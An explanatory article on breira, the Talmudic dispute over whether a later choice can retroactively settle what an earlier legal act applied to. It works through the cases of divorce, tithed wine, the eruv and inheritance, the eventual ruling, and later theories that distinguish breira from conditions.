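# Breira: the Talmudic dispute over whether a later choice can settle an earlier act

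## What is breira, and which cases raise it?

Breira (also spelled bereira or bererah) is a disputed concept in Jewish law concerning acts whose object nobody has yet chosen. For example, a man has a divorce written for "whichever wife I choose", or dedicates "the wine that I will separate". The sages of the Talmud disagreed about whether his later choice can settle what the earlier act applied to. The dispute arises in the laws of divorce, tithes, the Sabbath and inheritance, and philosophers have since drawn on it in work about time and the open future.

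### The bill of divorce

Talmudic law allowed a man more than one wife. To end a marriage, he handed his wife a get, a bill of divorce that a scribe had written with the couple's names. Suppose a man has two wives with the same name. He tells a scribe to write a get and says he will decide later which of the two to divorce with it. He later chooses one and gives her the document. Although the names are correct, the get is unfit under Mishnah Gittin 3:1, and he cannot divorce either woman with it.

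In Deuteronomy 24:1, the husband "writes for her" a bill of divorce, or get, and puts it in her hand. The sages read "for her" to mean that the get must be written for the particular woman being divorced. In the Talmud's discussion, which Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, publishes with a translation, they use the wording of the verse to exclude several kinds of document. A get that a scribe wrote as an exercise is invalid, even if the names happen to match a real couple. If a man orders a get for his own wife and then changes his mind, a neighbour cannot use it, even if the two couples have the same names. And a husband who has two wives with the same name and orders a get for the older cannot use it to divorce the younger.

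So the get must be for a particular wife when the scribe writes it, and the names cannot determine which one. In the case of the older and the younger wife, the get was written for one of them, and the husband later wanted to use it for the other. When he orders a get for whichever wife he will choose, he has not yet chosen either. The Talmud explains that the Mishnah includes this extra case to teach a further rule, that handing the get to one wife does not make it true that the scribe wrote it for her.

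Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Daf 25a-26a*, a lesson on this passage from an Israeli Talmudic academy, offers a plausible explanation of why her identity matters so much, even though people often attach conditions to divorces. A man who divorces a particular wife on condition that it rains tomorrow leaves only a side matter open, whereas the woman's identity is part of what a get is.

### The term and the texts

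Breira is retroactive clarification, in which a later event or choice fixes which object or person an earlier legal act applied to. Those who accept it hold *yesh breira*, "there is breira", while those who reject it hold *ein breira*, "there is no breira", because they think a later choice cannot determine what the earlier act applied to. The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Bererah*, an entry from the early 1900s, derives the word from a verb meaning "to choose" or "to select", with "clear" as a secondary sense.

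The Mishnah is a collection of laws from the land of Israel, edited in the early third century, and the tannaim are the sages whose rulings it preserves. A baraita is a teaching of the tannaim that is not in the Mishnah but appears in the Talmud; many such teachings also survive in the Tosefta, a companion collection. The amoraim are the later sages whose debates about all this material fill the Talmud. There are two Talmuds, one from the land of Israel (the Jerusalem Talmud) and a longer one from Babylonia, which is usually what people mean by "the Talmud". The sages also distinguished biblical law, meaning obligations they held to come from the Torah, from rabbinic law, which the rabbis had instituted themselves, and the eventual ruling on breira depends on that distinction.

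The word breira appears in none of the Mishnah passages about the get, the wine and the eruv. The Jewish Encyclopedia argues from this that the tannaim had no such concept, and that the amoraim of Babylonia developed it and read it back into older rulings. The entry is old and argues for its own theory, but the translator's notes to Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Demai.7.4* support it on one point. They say that retroactive clarification, which is central to the Babylonian discussion, plays no part in the Jerusalem Talmud's treatment of the wine. It is safest to treat the cases as older and breira as a later account of what they have in common.

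### The wine

Produce of the land of Israel was *tevel*, untithed and forbidden to eat or drink, until its owner set certain portions aside. Terumah went to a priest and the first tithe to a Levite. The owner kept the second tithe but had to consume it in Jerusalem, unless he redeemed it by transferring its sanctity to money.

Mishnah Demai 7:4 concerns a man who buys wine from Samaritans, who are presumed not to have tithed it. He declares that two log which he will separate later are terumah, ten are first tithe and nine are second tithe, and then he drinks. (A log is a liquid measure, between a third and a half of a litre on most estimates.) The Mishnah doesn't say how much wine he bought. Commentators supply a total of 100 log because two log is then one-fiftieth of the wine. Hadran's *Gittin 25*, a study page on the Talmud's main discussion of breira, gives one-fiftieth as the average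 measure of terumah.

The declared figures are rounded. Obadiah of Bertinoro, the fifteenth-century commentator whose notes accompany *Mishnayos Demai Perek 7 Mishnah 4*, calculates each tithe as a tenth of what remains after the previous portion is removed.

| Portion | Declared (log) | Exact (log) | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terumah | 2 | 2 | A priest |
| First tithe | 10 | 9.8 (a tenth of 98) | A Levite |
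| Second tithe | 9 | 8.82 (a tenth of 88.2) | The owner, in Jerusalem or after redemption |
| Ordinary wine | 79 | 79.38 | The owner |

The sources give different reasons why the man does not pour off the 21 log right away. In the Tosefta's version, it is Friday and he forgot to tithe. Bertinoro sets the scene at twilight on Friday, when it may already be the Sabbath and the sages forbade separating tithes from produce that was certainly untithed. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, gives that explanation in one place and in another suggests that the man has no vessel to hold the separated portions.

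The Tosafists, French and German commentators of the next two centuries, saw a difficulty in the Sabbath explanation. If a man may not put produce right on the Sabbath, he should not be allowed to do it by speaking either. They answered that he speaks at twilight, when the sages had banned separating the portions but not naming them. Daf Notes' *Two Lugin* (2008) also reports a bolder defence of Rashi from the *Kaftor va-Ferach*, a fourteenth-century work on the laws of the land of Israel. On this view the man does nothing on the Sabbath. He separates the portions afterwards, and the separation puts the wine right retroactively, which presupposes breira.

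Suppose his household drinks 10 log over the Sabbath, and on Saturday night he draws off 21 log for the priest, the Levite and the second tithe.

If there is breira, the 21 log that he draws on Saturday night are the ones he designated on Friday. They became terumah and tithes when he spoke, though nobody could have pointed to them in the wineskin. The other 79 log became ordinary wine at the same moment. His household drank 10 of those 79, leaving 69, so nobody has drunk anything forbidden.

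Without breira, his declaration on Friday had no effect, because there were no particular two log for the word "terumah" to apply to. The wine was still tevel when his household drank 10 log of it. Separating the portions on Saturday night can help only the 90 log that remain.

The Yeshivat Har Etzion lesson draws a second possibility from Rabbi Isaac, a leading Tosafist known as the Ri. Even if later events clarify nothing, the declaration may still take doubtful effect on all the wine in the skin, because every drop could equally end up among the two log. On this reading the wine is no longer tevel but doubtful terumah, which only a priest may drink. A buyer who is not a priest has still done wrong by drinking it, but he has broken a different rule.

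Relying on breira also exposes the buyer to accidents. According to the Tosefta, Rabbi Meir allowed the procedure, and the three sages who forbade it asked him what would happen if the wineskin burst. If it bursts on Saturday afternoon, nobody will ever separate anything from it, so there are no "two log that I will separate", and the wine that the household drank on Friday night was tevel all along. Rabbi Meir replied, in effect, that he would worry about that when it burst. The Jerusalem Talmud adds more everyday mishaps. The buyer might pour the wine into another container, so that his declaration no longer fits it, or forget and drink the remainder.

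Interpreters disagree about what the man does before he drinks. The Hebrew verb in the Mishnah can mean that he redeems the second tithe, and both the Jerusalem Talmud's translator and the version of the Babylonian Talmud on Sefaria read it that way. Bertinoro read it as "he begins", or else "he mixes" the wine with water, because to redeem the nine log the man would have to say where in the skin they lie, which he may not do at twilight. The argument about breira is the same on either reading, since the man must still leave enough wine for the terumah and the first tithe.

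### The eruv

On the Sabbath a person may not walk more than 2,000 cubits, about a kilometre, beyond the inhabited area where he is staying. He can move the centre of that range with an eruv, which here means food for a meal, placed at a spot outside the town before the Sabbath. The law then treats that spot as his place for the day. According to Steinsaltz Center's *Yoma 56a-b* (2014), he gains no extra freedom of movement. If he puts the food 2,000 cubits east of the town, he can walk up to 4,000 cubits east of it but gives up his whole range to the west.

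In Mishnah Eruvin 3:5, a man wants to be able to go in either direction. He puts food on each side of the town and declares that his eruv is the one on whichever side a sage comes from. If sages come from both sides, he will go wherever he wishes. If none comes, he will be like everyone else in town, and neither eruv counts. The same Mishnah has a version about gentiles in which the directions are reversed, so if they come from the east, his eruv is the one in the west. According to the discussion on Sefaria, this is because the visitor may be a tax collector, whom he would rather avoid.

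An eruv has to take effect as the Sabbath begins. A baraita, also in the text on Sefaria, shows how strictly this could apply. A man tells five people that he is setting up an eruv for whichever of them he will choose. The eruv is valid if he chooses while it is still day, but not if he chooses after nightfall.

A sage then arrives on Saturday morning 3,000 cubits to the east. If there is breira, the sage's arrival settles that the eastern food marked the man's place from nightfall on Friday, and the man can walk out to hear him. If there is no breira, no particular spot had become the man's place when the Sabbath began, so the eruv has no effect and a walk of 3,000 cubits takes him past his limit.

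The Mishnah does not specify when the sage arrived, though the timing matters a good deal. Rabbi Yohanan, a third-century amora, used this gap to explain a version of the law in which the declaration works for a single sage but fails when two arrive and the man has to choose between them. He proposed that in the valid case the sage had already come by twilight, so the right eruv was fixed in time even though the man had not yet heard.

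### What the cases share

The rulings in the three Mishnah passages differ. The husband's get is unfit, while the buyer may drink his wine and the man with two eruvin may rely on his declaration. But in all three cases, someone performs an act that the law requires to have a definite object by a certain moment (when the scribe writes, when the first cup is poured, or when the Sabbath begins). At that moment there are still several candidates, and a choice or an arrival singles one out only afterwards.

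Inheritance fits this pattern less neatly. Brothers inherit their father's land together and later divide it. If there is breira, the field each brother receives was his from the moment their father died. If there is not, each brother had a share in all the land, and by dividing it they bought their portions from one another. This matters in the Jubilee year, when purchased land goes back to its earlier owners, because brothers who count as buyers would have to pool their fields again. The Jewish Encyclopedia points out that the man with the eruv announced his alternatives beforehand, while the brothers announced nothing.

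Other cases look like breira but are not. A father tells his children that he is slaughtering the Passover lamb for whichever of them reaches Jerusalem first. Only people who joined the group before the slaughter may share the lamb, so the winner seems to become a member after the slaughter. According to Hadran, Rabbi Yohanan explains that the father had included all of them from the start and invented the race to hurry them. A baraita records a family in which the daughters beat the sons; it calls the sons lazy but does not say that they missed the meal.

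A man may likewise try to redeem his second tithe with "the coin that comes up in my hand" from a pouch. If the pouch holds several coins, his draw must determine which coin his words applied to, and the sages disagreed about whether it can. If he says "the new coin" and the pouch holds only one new coin, his words already identify it, so even the sage who rejects the first redemption accepts this one.

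## Which sages accepted breira, and what became the law?

### The four sages of the wine dispute

In the Tosefta's version of the wine case, Rabbi Meir let the buyer drink at once, while Rabbi Yehuda, Rabbi Yosei and Rabbi Shimon forbade it. All four taught in the second century. The buyer's declaration seems to depend on breira, so Rabbi Meir appears to accept breira and the other three appear to reject it.

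Their objection that the wineskin might burst makes this less certain. Sages who rejected breira would have had no reason to raise it, because for them the wine stays untithed even if the skin holds. It sounds more like an objection from sages who thought a later separation would work but feared it might never happen.

On the other hand, the three may have been arguing from a premise they didn't share, that even if Rabbi Meir was right about breira, he should still have worried about the wineskin. The Talmud, in the text on Sefaria, suggests a similar reading, in which the three had a separate reason for the ban and used the wineskin to argue with Rabbi Meir on his terms. The exchange is therefore compatible with either view of breira.

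### Sages with rulings on both sides

Much of the discussion in Eruvin 36b–38a starts from the assumption that a sage who rejects breira for wine will reject it everywhere. But each of the three sages who reject it for wine also had a ruling that seemed to accept it, and the amoraim worked hard to resolve the conflicts.

Rabbi Yehuda seems to accept breira in the Mishnah about the man with food on both sides of town, since he adds only that if two sages come and one is the man's teacher, the man must go to his teacher. But a sage named Ayo reported that Rabbi Yehuda allowed the declaration for a single sage and not for a choice between two. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Understanding Bereira* recounts that the Babylonian amora Rav set the Mishnah aside in favour of Ayo's report, which puts Rabbi Yehuda against breira in both cases.

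The amora Ulla, by contrast, rejected Ayo's report and then had to explain why Rabbi Yehuda forbade the wine. In Sefaria's text, he solved this by grouping the names differently, so that Rabbi Meir and Rabbi Yehuda permit the wine and only Rabbi Yosei and Rabbi Shimon forbid it. In Hebrew, this takes little more than moving a pause and an "and".

Rabbi Yosei had three awkward rulings. The first concerns the birds that women brought to the Temple after childbirth, one as a sin-offering and one as a burnt-offering. If two women bought their birds together without saying which were whose, Rabbi Yosei let the priest decide when offering them. The amora Rabbah replied that the women had agreed in advance to leave the decision to the priest.

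In the second, a man who is careful about tithes buys vegetables for himself and, on request, a bundle for a neighbour who is not. Rabbi Yosei says the buyer need not tithe the bundle he hands over, as if it had belonged to the neighbour since the purchase. In the third, Rabbi Yosei accepts the redemption of second tithe with whichever coin comes up from the pouch.

For the vegetables and the coin, the editors swapped the names, so that Rabbi Yosei becomes the strict one. They then asked why anyone should rewrite two teachings to save one. They had a good answer for the coin, because later in that teaching Rabbi Yosei "concedes" that the redemption works when the man names the one new coin in the pouch. He could concede this only if he had denied the first redemption. They offered no such evidence for the vegetables, where the swap rests on the wish to make Rabbi Yosei consistent.

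Rabbi Shimon's case produced the distinction that later became law. A man sets up an eruv for every Sabbath of the year and decides each week whether to use it. If he decides after nightfall, Rabbi Shimon accepts the eruv and the other sages do not. To reconcile this with his ruling on the wine, the amora Rav Yosef again swapped the names. The editors pointed out that it would be easier to say Rabbi Shimon rejects breira in biblical law, which governs terumah, and accepts it in rabbinic law, which governs the eruv. Rav Yosef could not use this solution because he held that a sage either accepts breira in both kinds of law or rejects it in both.

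Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian amora, argued that the wine ruling had nothing to do with breira. The Torah calls terumah the "first" of the produce, so when someone names it, the remainder must be recognisable, and in a full wineskin it is not. His contemporary Abaye objected with the case of a man who has two untithed pomegranates and declares that if it rains today the first is terumah for the second, and if it stays dry the second is terumah for the first. On Rava's reasoning the declaration would fail whatever the weather, which Abaye found absurd. Abaye added that Rabbi Shimon let a man name terumah "inside" a pile of produce without saying where. Rava answered that the outside of the pile is then recognisably ordinary produce, and he could therefore accept that the pomegranate declaration fails.

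### The get and the Passover lamb

The debate in Gittin began when Rav Hoshaya asked Rav Yehuda about a husband who orders a get for whichever wife comes out of the door first. Rav Yehuda (a Babylonian amora, not the tanna Rabbi Yehuda) cited the Mishnah's rule that a get for "whichever I choose" is unfit, and inferred from it that there is no breira.

Rav Hoshaya objected by citing the case of the children racing to Jerusalem for the Passover lamb. Rav Yehuda answered with Rabbi Yohanan's explanation that the children had all been members of the group from the start. The wording of the Mishnah supports this explanation. The first child to arrive gains a share for the others as well, which could not happen after the slaughter unless they already belonged to the group. Steinsaltz Center's *Gittin 25a-b* (2016) adds that these were adult children with their own duty to take part, so their father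 would have needed to enrol them.

Abaye noticed that the two men had mixed different kinds of case. The wife at the door and the children on the road decide the matter by their own acts, while the husband in the Mishnah keeps the choice for himself. Rava saw no difficulty, because a sage might well hold the same view of both kinds.

Hadran's text then gives two counterexamples from Rav Mesharshiyya, another amora. Rabbi Yehuda and Rabbi Shimon both forbade the wine, where the buyer himself picks out the portions later. Yet Rabbi Yehuda accepted the get of a sick man who tells his wife, "This is your get from now if I die of this illness." She remains married while he lives, and the get takes effect when he dies. It can only do so retroactively, because a dead man cannot divorce. Rabbi Shimon held that if a man betroths a woman on condition that his father approves, the father's decision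 determines whether the betrothal is valid. Both sages seem to accept breira when the outcome depends on someone or something else, and to reject it when the man leaves the choice to himself.

In Hadran's *Gittin 26*, Rava replies that both sages accept breira in every case and forbade the wine only because the skin might burst. Rava is therefore credited with two different reasons for Rabbi Shimon's ban, the recognisable remainder in Eruvin and the risk of the wineskin bursting in Gittin. If either is right, the ban is not evidence that Rabbi Shimon rejected breira.

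Abaye's distinction is hard to justify, because a father's decision is just like a husband's, whether the future is open or already settled. Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that the difference lies in the man's mind. A husband who means to choose later knows that he could pick either wife, and this awareness stops his words from applying to one of them now. This would explain the pattern, although nobody in the Talmud's debate offers this explanation.

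### The woman and the priest

The amoraim also disagreed about whether a woman who received the get for "whichever I choose" could marry a priest. A priest may not marry a divorced woman (Leviticus 21:7), and the sages extended the ban to some women whose get was invalid but still had "the scent of a get". Shmuel said that all four of the Mishnah's unfit documents had this effect, and Rav said that all but the scribe's exercise did. Ze'iri and Rav Asi thought that only the get for "whichever I choose" did, and Rabbi Yohanan said that none did.

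The editors traced Rabbi Yohanan's view of the last document to his rejection of breira. If a later choice cannot settle whom the scribe wrote for, he wrote for nobody, and the document is not a get. It is less clear whether Ze'iri accepted breira. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Rei’ach Ha-get* reads him as accepting it. On that reading, the scribe did write for a particular woman, and the get fails only because the husband had no clear intention at the time. The notes in Hadran's translation say instead that the sages who barred her were unsure whether breira works. The second reading is simpler, because a sage who fully accepted breira would need an extra reason to call the get unfit.

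### Brothers and partners

Rabbi Yohanan applied the same view to inheritance, ruling that brothers who divide their father's land count as buyers and must pool it again in the Jubilee year.

The editors asked why Rabbi Yohanan needed to rule on both the get and the land. They answered that either ruling alone could have been explained more narrowly. The get might fail because the requirement to write it "for her" is especially demanding. The brothers might return the land because Rabbi Yohanan was being strict, or because the Jubilee is meant to put all land back as it first was. From the two rulings together, the editors concluded that he rejected breira in general. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since both narrow explanations could be true.

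The brothers' case is not obviously about breira. In *Retroactive Clarification*, a reader objected to the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham that no brother had the power to take a particular field when the father died. Abraham answered that inheritance takes effect by Torah law, not by any act of the family. If there is breira, that law could have given each brother, from the start, the field he eventually received.

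In Bava Kamma 69b, some owners set coins aside to redeem the sacred fruit that other people took from their vineyards. Rabbi Yohanan held that such an owner should say "everything that will be picked", not "everything already picked". When the owner speaks, nothing yet distinguishes the fruit that people will take from the fruit they will leave, so Rabbi Yohanan seems to accept breira after all. The Talmud's editors contrast this with his ruling on the brothers. The distinction between biblical and rabbinic law does not resolve the difficulty, because both the Jubilee and the sanctity of the fruit come from the Torah.

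Two partners who share a courtyard quarrel, and each vows to take no benefit from the other's property. The Sages in Nedarim 45b forbid both to enter, since every step would be partly on the other man's ground. Rabbi Eliezer ben Yaakov lets each enter, because each is entering his own property. The blog post *Nedarim 45* (mkerzner, 2015) explains his ruling through breira, saying that when a partner walks in, it becomes clear that the two had agreed from the start that the ground would be his at that time. If the courtyard is large enough to divide, even Rabbi Eliezer ben Yaakov makes them divide it first.

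### How old is the general rule?

Neither partner in the courtyard mentioned a later choice. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, the editors of the Talmud assumed that the two tannaitic rulings on the case rested on opposite views of breira. This fits the entry's theory that the concept came from the amoraim. The repairs in Eruvin also fit that theory, because later sages should not have needed to swap so many names if the tannaim had decided their cases by a general rule.

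The Jerusalem Talmud offers some further support. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Gittin.3.1*, the sages ask whether handing the get to one wife could make it as if the scribe had written it for her from the start. This is the question of breira, though they don't use the word. They answer by comparing the case to Rabbi Shimon's ruling on two bells, one for a door and one for an animal. Only the animal's bell can become ritually impure. Rabbi Shimon held that neither bell could become impure until the owner said which was for the animal, and that this decision did not affect the past. Rabbi Yohanan's lenient view of the woman and the priest appears in the same passage, but the sages there derive it from his ruling on scribes' prepared forms, whereas the Babylonian Talmud links it to breira and the brothers.

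Still, sages can follow a principle without naming it. In *Talmudic Reasoning*, Leib Moscovitz (2002) traces how rabbinic law became more abstract. Most early rulings concern particular physical things, and explicit general concepts become common only later. But he distinguishes the wording of a ruling from the thinking behind it. When the Mishnah makes a man pay for injuries caused by a jug he left in the street, the jug plainly stands for obstacles in general, although the text doesn't mention that category.

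The wine dispute may be similar. The three sages warned Rabbi Meir that the buyer might turn out "retroactively" to have drunk untithed wine, so the tannaim had thought about later events changing the status of earlier acts. But they probably had no single rule covering divorce, wine, the eruv and inheritance. Louis Jacobs devotes a chapter of *The Talmudic Argument* to that rule and calls it "retrospective specification".

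### The ruling

The passage that settled the law, Beitzah 37b–38a, concerns two people who buy a barrel of wine and an animal together before a festival and divide them on the day. On a festival, people may take their belongings only as far as they themselves may walk, and these two have different limits. If there is breira, each share already belonged to its eventual owner when the festival began, so he may take it as far as he may walk. If there is not, every part belonged to both owners at that moment, so each share must stay within the area where both may walk.

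Rav permitted the barrel and forbade the animal, while Shmuel forbade both. Hadran's *Beitzah 37* explains that Rav accepted breira but thought a living animal was different, because its parts draw nourishment from one another. Two colleagues challenged the explanation, and Rav had no reply.

The editors then report that Rabbi Hoshaya accepted breira and Rabbi Yohanan rejected it. But another of Rabbi Hoshaya's rulings seemed to conflict with this. A corpse in a house makes every doorway impure, since people might carry it out through any of them. Once someone decides which door to use, the other doorways are pure, but Rabbi Hoshaya said this applies only from then on. With breira, they would have been pure all along.

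So the editors tried swapping the two names, but then Rabbi Yohanan would accept breira, which contradicts his ruling on the brothers. They considered whether he rejected it only in biblical law, but he also rejected it for the eruv, which is rabbinic. As Hadran's *Beitzah 38* summarises, they restored the original names and applied the distinction to Rabbi Hoshaya, who accepts breira in rabbinic law and rejects it in biblical law. Mar Zutra, a later amora, taught that the law follows Rabbi Hoshaya, and this became the usual ruling. A get for "whichever I choose" is therefore unfit, but the man with two eruvin may rely on his declaration. The buyer may not drink his wine if the duty to tithe it is biblical.

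One explanation of the ruling is that the sages never settled whether breira works. According to the encyclopedia entry *Halakhah*, in doubtful cases they were strict about biblical law and lenient about rabbinic law, so they would have let people rely on breira only in rabbinic matters. Rabbi Hoshaya's rulings fit this explanation, since he was strict about the doorways and lenient about the barrel.

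The philosopher Sam Lebens, in the Association for the Philosophy of Judaism's *Breira*, objects that accepting breira is sometimes the stricter course, yet many authorities apply the ruling without exception. He gives no example, but the eruv is one. Suppose the sage comes from the east, where the man's food lies 2,000 cubits out, and on Saturday morning the man decides to visit a friend west of the town instead. If there is breira, his place for the day is in the east and he may not walk west of the town at all. If there is no breira, neither eruv took effect, and he may walk 2,000 cubits west like his neighbours. The lenient course would be to let him visit his friend, but the ruling forbids it.

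In biblical law, by contrast, rejecting breira can be the lenient course. Suppose a woman receives the "whichever I choose" get and then accepts betrothal from a second man. If her divorce were in doubt, she could not live with the second man, since she might still be married to the first. She would also need a get from the second man, since the divorce might have worked and the betrothal might be binding. A firm rule of no breira frees her from needing that second get, because her first marriage never ended and the betrothal was void. Rabbi Yohanan's ruling on the priest was lenient in the same way.

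A defender of the explanation could say that the sages resolved the doubt once for each kind of law and then kept that answer even where it was inconvenient. This defense is plausible for rabbinic law, where breira usually permits things, but weaker for divorce, where a mistaken leniency could leave a woman married to two men. The explanation is stronger if "no breira" leaves a lasting doubt, as the Tosafist Rabbi Isaac held about terumah. Applied to divorce, that reading would mean the woman needs the second get after all. Abraham contrasts it with a reading in which the original act has no legal effect.

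## How does breira differ from a condition, and how could it work?

Jewish law lets a man attach conditions to a divorce, including conditions about the future. A dying man, for example, can give a get that is valid "from now if I die of this illness". If he dies of it, the get is valid from a time when he was still alive. The law rejects breira in divorce, yet Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Catalan commentator, thought it far-fetched that anyone who rejected breira would invalidate all such gets. It seems odd that a later death can settle whether a get was valid when a later choice cannot settle whom it was for.

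In the Talmud, however, Rav Mesharshiyya cited this get as evidence that Rabbi Yehuda accepted breira. An account of how breira differs from a condition therefore has to explain both why most conditions work without breira and why the Talmud links a few to it.

### What and whether

A condition leaves open whether an act is valid, while breira leaves open what the act applies to. Michael Abraham's lecture *Topics in Talmudic Logic, Lecture 23* describes two cases Nahmanides used to illustrate this. In the first, a scribe writes a get for one particular wife, and the husband says it will be a get only if she is first out of the door tomorrow. That is a condition, and it works on every view. In the second, the husband orders a single get for whichever of his two wives is first out of the door, which requires breira. The same event decides both cases, but in the first it settles whether the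 get is valid. In the second, the get is supposed to be valid either way, and the event settles which woman it is for.

Yeshivat Har Etzion applies the same test to the Passover lamb. A speaker who says "I slaughter this for you, on condition that you reach Jerusalem first" names a particular child and adds a condition, while one who says "For whichever of you arrives first" doesn't name anyone. The sages derived the law of conditions from Numbers 32, where Moses promises the tribes of Reuben and Gad land east of the Jordan if they cross the river and fight. The tribes and the land were known, and the only uncertainty was whether the tribes would do their part.

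The eruv is harder to classify. The Talmud treats the declaration of a man with food on both sides of town as a case of breira, even when only one sage is expected. Yet the man seems to be making two ordinary conditions, one for each pile of food. Nahmanides responded with a rule that a stipulation about one thing is a condition, while a stipulation about two things depends on breira. Yeshivat Har Etzion says that Nahmanides gave no reason for this rule, and suggests that the man is making one complex declaration that leaves his place for the Sabbath undefined.

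Abraham uses Nahmanides' rule to find a way around breira. The husband could order two gets, one for each wife, each valid only if that wife leaves first. Each would then be for a definite woman, so it would work on every view. Abraham thinks two eruvin with separate conditions would work too. His argument is convincing for the gets, but for the eruvin it would make the outcome depend on whether the man makes one declaration or two. A person has only one place on the Sabbath, so he seems to leave the same question open however he words it.

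### Conditions that seem to need breira

Haim Sabato (2014), in a Hebrew article on condition and breira in betrothal, quotes Rashi's comment that the dying man made his get depend on the one who holds his life and death in his hands. When the man dies, Rashi adds, it becomes clear that he was already "fit to die" of this illness when he gave the get. Yeshivat Har Etzion takes Rashi to mean that a condition needs breira if neither party can control whether it happens. A condition the wife can fulfil, such as paying her husband 200 zuz (silver coins), does not need it.

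The lesson suggests a reason why control should matter, based on another of Rashi's comments, that someone who answers "Amen" to a condition takes on a duty to fulfil it. Akiva Eger, an eighteenth- and nineteenth-century commentator, objected that a condition has two equal sides, and "Amen" accepts both. But the tribes of Reuben and Gad committed themselves to fight, so Rashi may have seen a condition as a way of binding someone to do something. Nobody can undertake to die of an illness, so the dying man's words would not be a condition in this sense.

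Nahmanides objected that, on this reading, a get conditional on rain would need breira too, and anyone who rejected breira would have to reject every deathbed get. His objection is strong, given the eventual ruling on divorce.

The Tosafists looked for something undefined in the get itself. A sick husband wants to go on living with his wife as long as he can, so they took him to mean that the divorce should begin an hour before his death. Although the woman is known, that hour is not determined until he dies, and only breira could supply it. This fits the Mishnah, where Rabbi Yehuda says that in the meantime she is a married woman in every respect. It also suggests an answer to the original puzzle, since if the husband wanted the divorce to begin when he handed over the get, nothing would be undefined and his death would be an ordinary condition.

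The betrothal "if Father approves" is harder to explain, because both the woman and the time are known. The Tosafists resorted to Rashi's idea of control. The Ritva, a Spanish commentator who lived in the generations after Nahmanides, read the words as "if Father approves now". The father has not yet heard about the match, so only breira could make his later consent count as approval at the moment of betrothal.

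Nahmanides compared a groom who defers to his father to a man who betroths a woman on condition that he himself will want to. As Yeshivat Har Etzion explains it, the man who sets that condition has not yet decided to marry her, and a betrothal needs that decision. The groom who defers to his father has not decided either, because his own wish depends on what his father will say.

Nahmanides' approach is the most convincing of these because it can explain all the cases the same way. The identity of the woman and the will to marry her are parts of the act, and the Tosafists' missing hour can be counted as another. An act that lacks one of these parts needs breira, while a complete act with something outside it still undecided has an ordinary condition. But the approach depends heavily on what counts as part of the act.

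### The Rashba's field

Nahmanides' student Shlomo ibn Adret (1235–1310), a rabbi in Barcelona known as the Rashba, added a test about timing. Someone asked him about a man who sells "one of my fields" without saying which, and may hand over whichever he likes. The questioner wanted to know how the buyer acquires the field if there is no breira.

In the reply, which Abraham quotes in his lecture, the Rashba held that breira matters only when an act is invalid unless it turns out to have taken effect from the outset. The sale of the field can take effect on the day the seller hands it over, so it does not need to be retroactive. But a get must be for a particular woman when the scribe writes it, and an eruv must take effect at twilight. Abraham points out that the wine would not raise the issue either if the buyer poured off the portions before drinking.

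The test explains why a missing detail is harmless unless the law requires it before the later event supplies it. But the Rashba also listed "from now if I die" among the cases of breira, because without breira the get would take effect after death. That makes deathbed gets depend on breira again, which his teacher had thought far-fetched. The Rashba may just have been repeating the Talmud's examples.

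Later authorities still disagreed about how to distinguish a condition from breira. *Be'ohala shel Torah*, a modern Hebrew collection of rabbinic responsa, discusses tithes that take effect only after the portion has become clear. According to its summary, the Chazon Ish (Avraham Karelitz, 1878–1953) regarded a condition in this case as a form of breira, while Shlomo Zalman Auerbach (1910–1995) considered it preferable to breira.

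### A later cause or a later mark

*Temporal Logic in the Talmud* (Abraham, Belfer and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes breira from a condition differently. It connects conditions with backward causation, in which a later event brings about an earlier effect, and breira with things that people define by future events.

Abraham's account of conditions follows Shimon Shkop, a Lithuanian Talmudist of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In *Topics in Talmudic Logic, Lecture 22*, he gives Shkop's formula that a condition works "from now on, retroactively". His model is the annulment of a vow. The vow binds the person who made it until a sage annuls it, and afterwards the law treats that person as never having vowed.

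Suppose a husband gives his wife a get on Sunday, saying it takes effect "from now, on condition that you give me 200 zuz", and she pays on Thursday. On Shkop's account, the payment causes the divorce. Before Thursday there is no basis for treating her as divorced, but from Thursday on the law treats her as having been divorced since Sunday.

A more common view is that the payment only reveals what was already true, just as a father may learn from a messenger whether his child is a boy or a girl. Abraham objects in another lecture that the child's sex was fixed before the messenger arrived, whereas a condition could still turn out either way. He concedes that the common view could hold if being divorced is a legal status that depends, by definition, on whether a statement about the future is true.

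Medieval rulings give Shkop some support. Abraham's list of them includes one by the Rosh, Asher ben Yehiel, who let a husband cancel a condition so that the get took effect without it. This is easier to explain if the get's validity was still unsettled when he cancelled it. The ruling is not conclusive, because one could also read the husband's original words as "if you pay or I release you".

On Abraham's account, breira doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one. The scribe's writing produces the get, and the wife's exit tomorrow only shows which woman it was for. Abraham compares this with a prediction. If the younger wife leaves first tomorrow, the prediction that she will do so is true today, and her exit need not cause anything today. Similarly, "the woman who will leave first" can describe one woman today, even if nobody can yet tell who she is.

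The wine case fits this account well. Rabbi Meir let the buyer drink on Friday night, before he had separated anything, which makes sense if the separation on Saturday night only marks portions that are already there. If it worked like the payment of 200 zuz, there would be no terumah in the skin until Saturday night, and the buyer could not rely on it a day early. The eruv case does not test this account, because the man waits for the sage to arrive before he walks.

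A ruling by Isaiah di Trani, a thirteenth-century Italian Talmudist, also fits. As Abraham recounts in his column *Ontic and Epistemic Doubt C*, di Trani considered a man who betroths one of five women without saying which. He cannot choose one afterwards, and all five need a get. If he had said "whichever I will want tomorrow", those who accept breira would let his choice settle the matter. The later choice works only if the original words referred to it. However, a gloss printed with the Ritva's commentary assumes that the man could choose even without having said this.

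### Why would anyone reject a mark?

Abraham's account makes it surprising that everyone accepts conditions but the sages disagreed about breira. On his view, a condition needs a cause in the future, while breira needs only a description. He acknowledges this problem in his lecture and says that accepting breira is the simple position and rejecting it needs explaining.

One way to look for an explanation is to ask whether the problem with breira lies in the act a person performs or in the act's intended legal effect, a question that a Hebrew article on the definition of breira credits to Shkop. Chanoch Waxman, a rabbi at Yeshivat Har Etzion, develops a version of the first answer in the *Symposium on Eli Hirsch's "Talmudic Destiny"*, which the Association for the Philosophy of Judaism hosted in 2013 to discuss a paper by Hirsch, a philosopher.

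Waxman divides a legal transaction into a person's intention, an action and the resulting change in status. On one model, the intention changes the status and the action only expresses the intention. A man can then transfer "the house that my wife will choose" as long as his words refer to a house, which they do if there is already a fact about which one she will choose.

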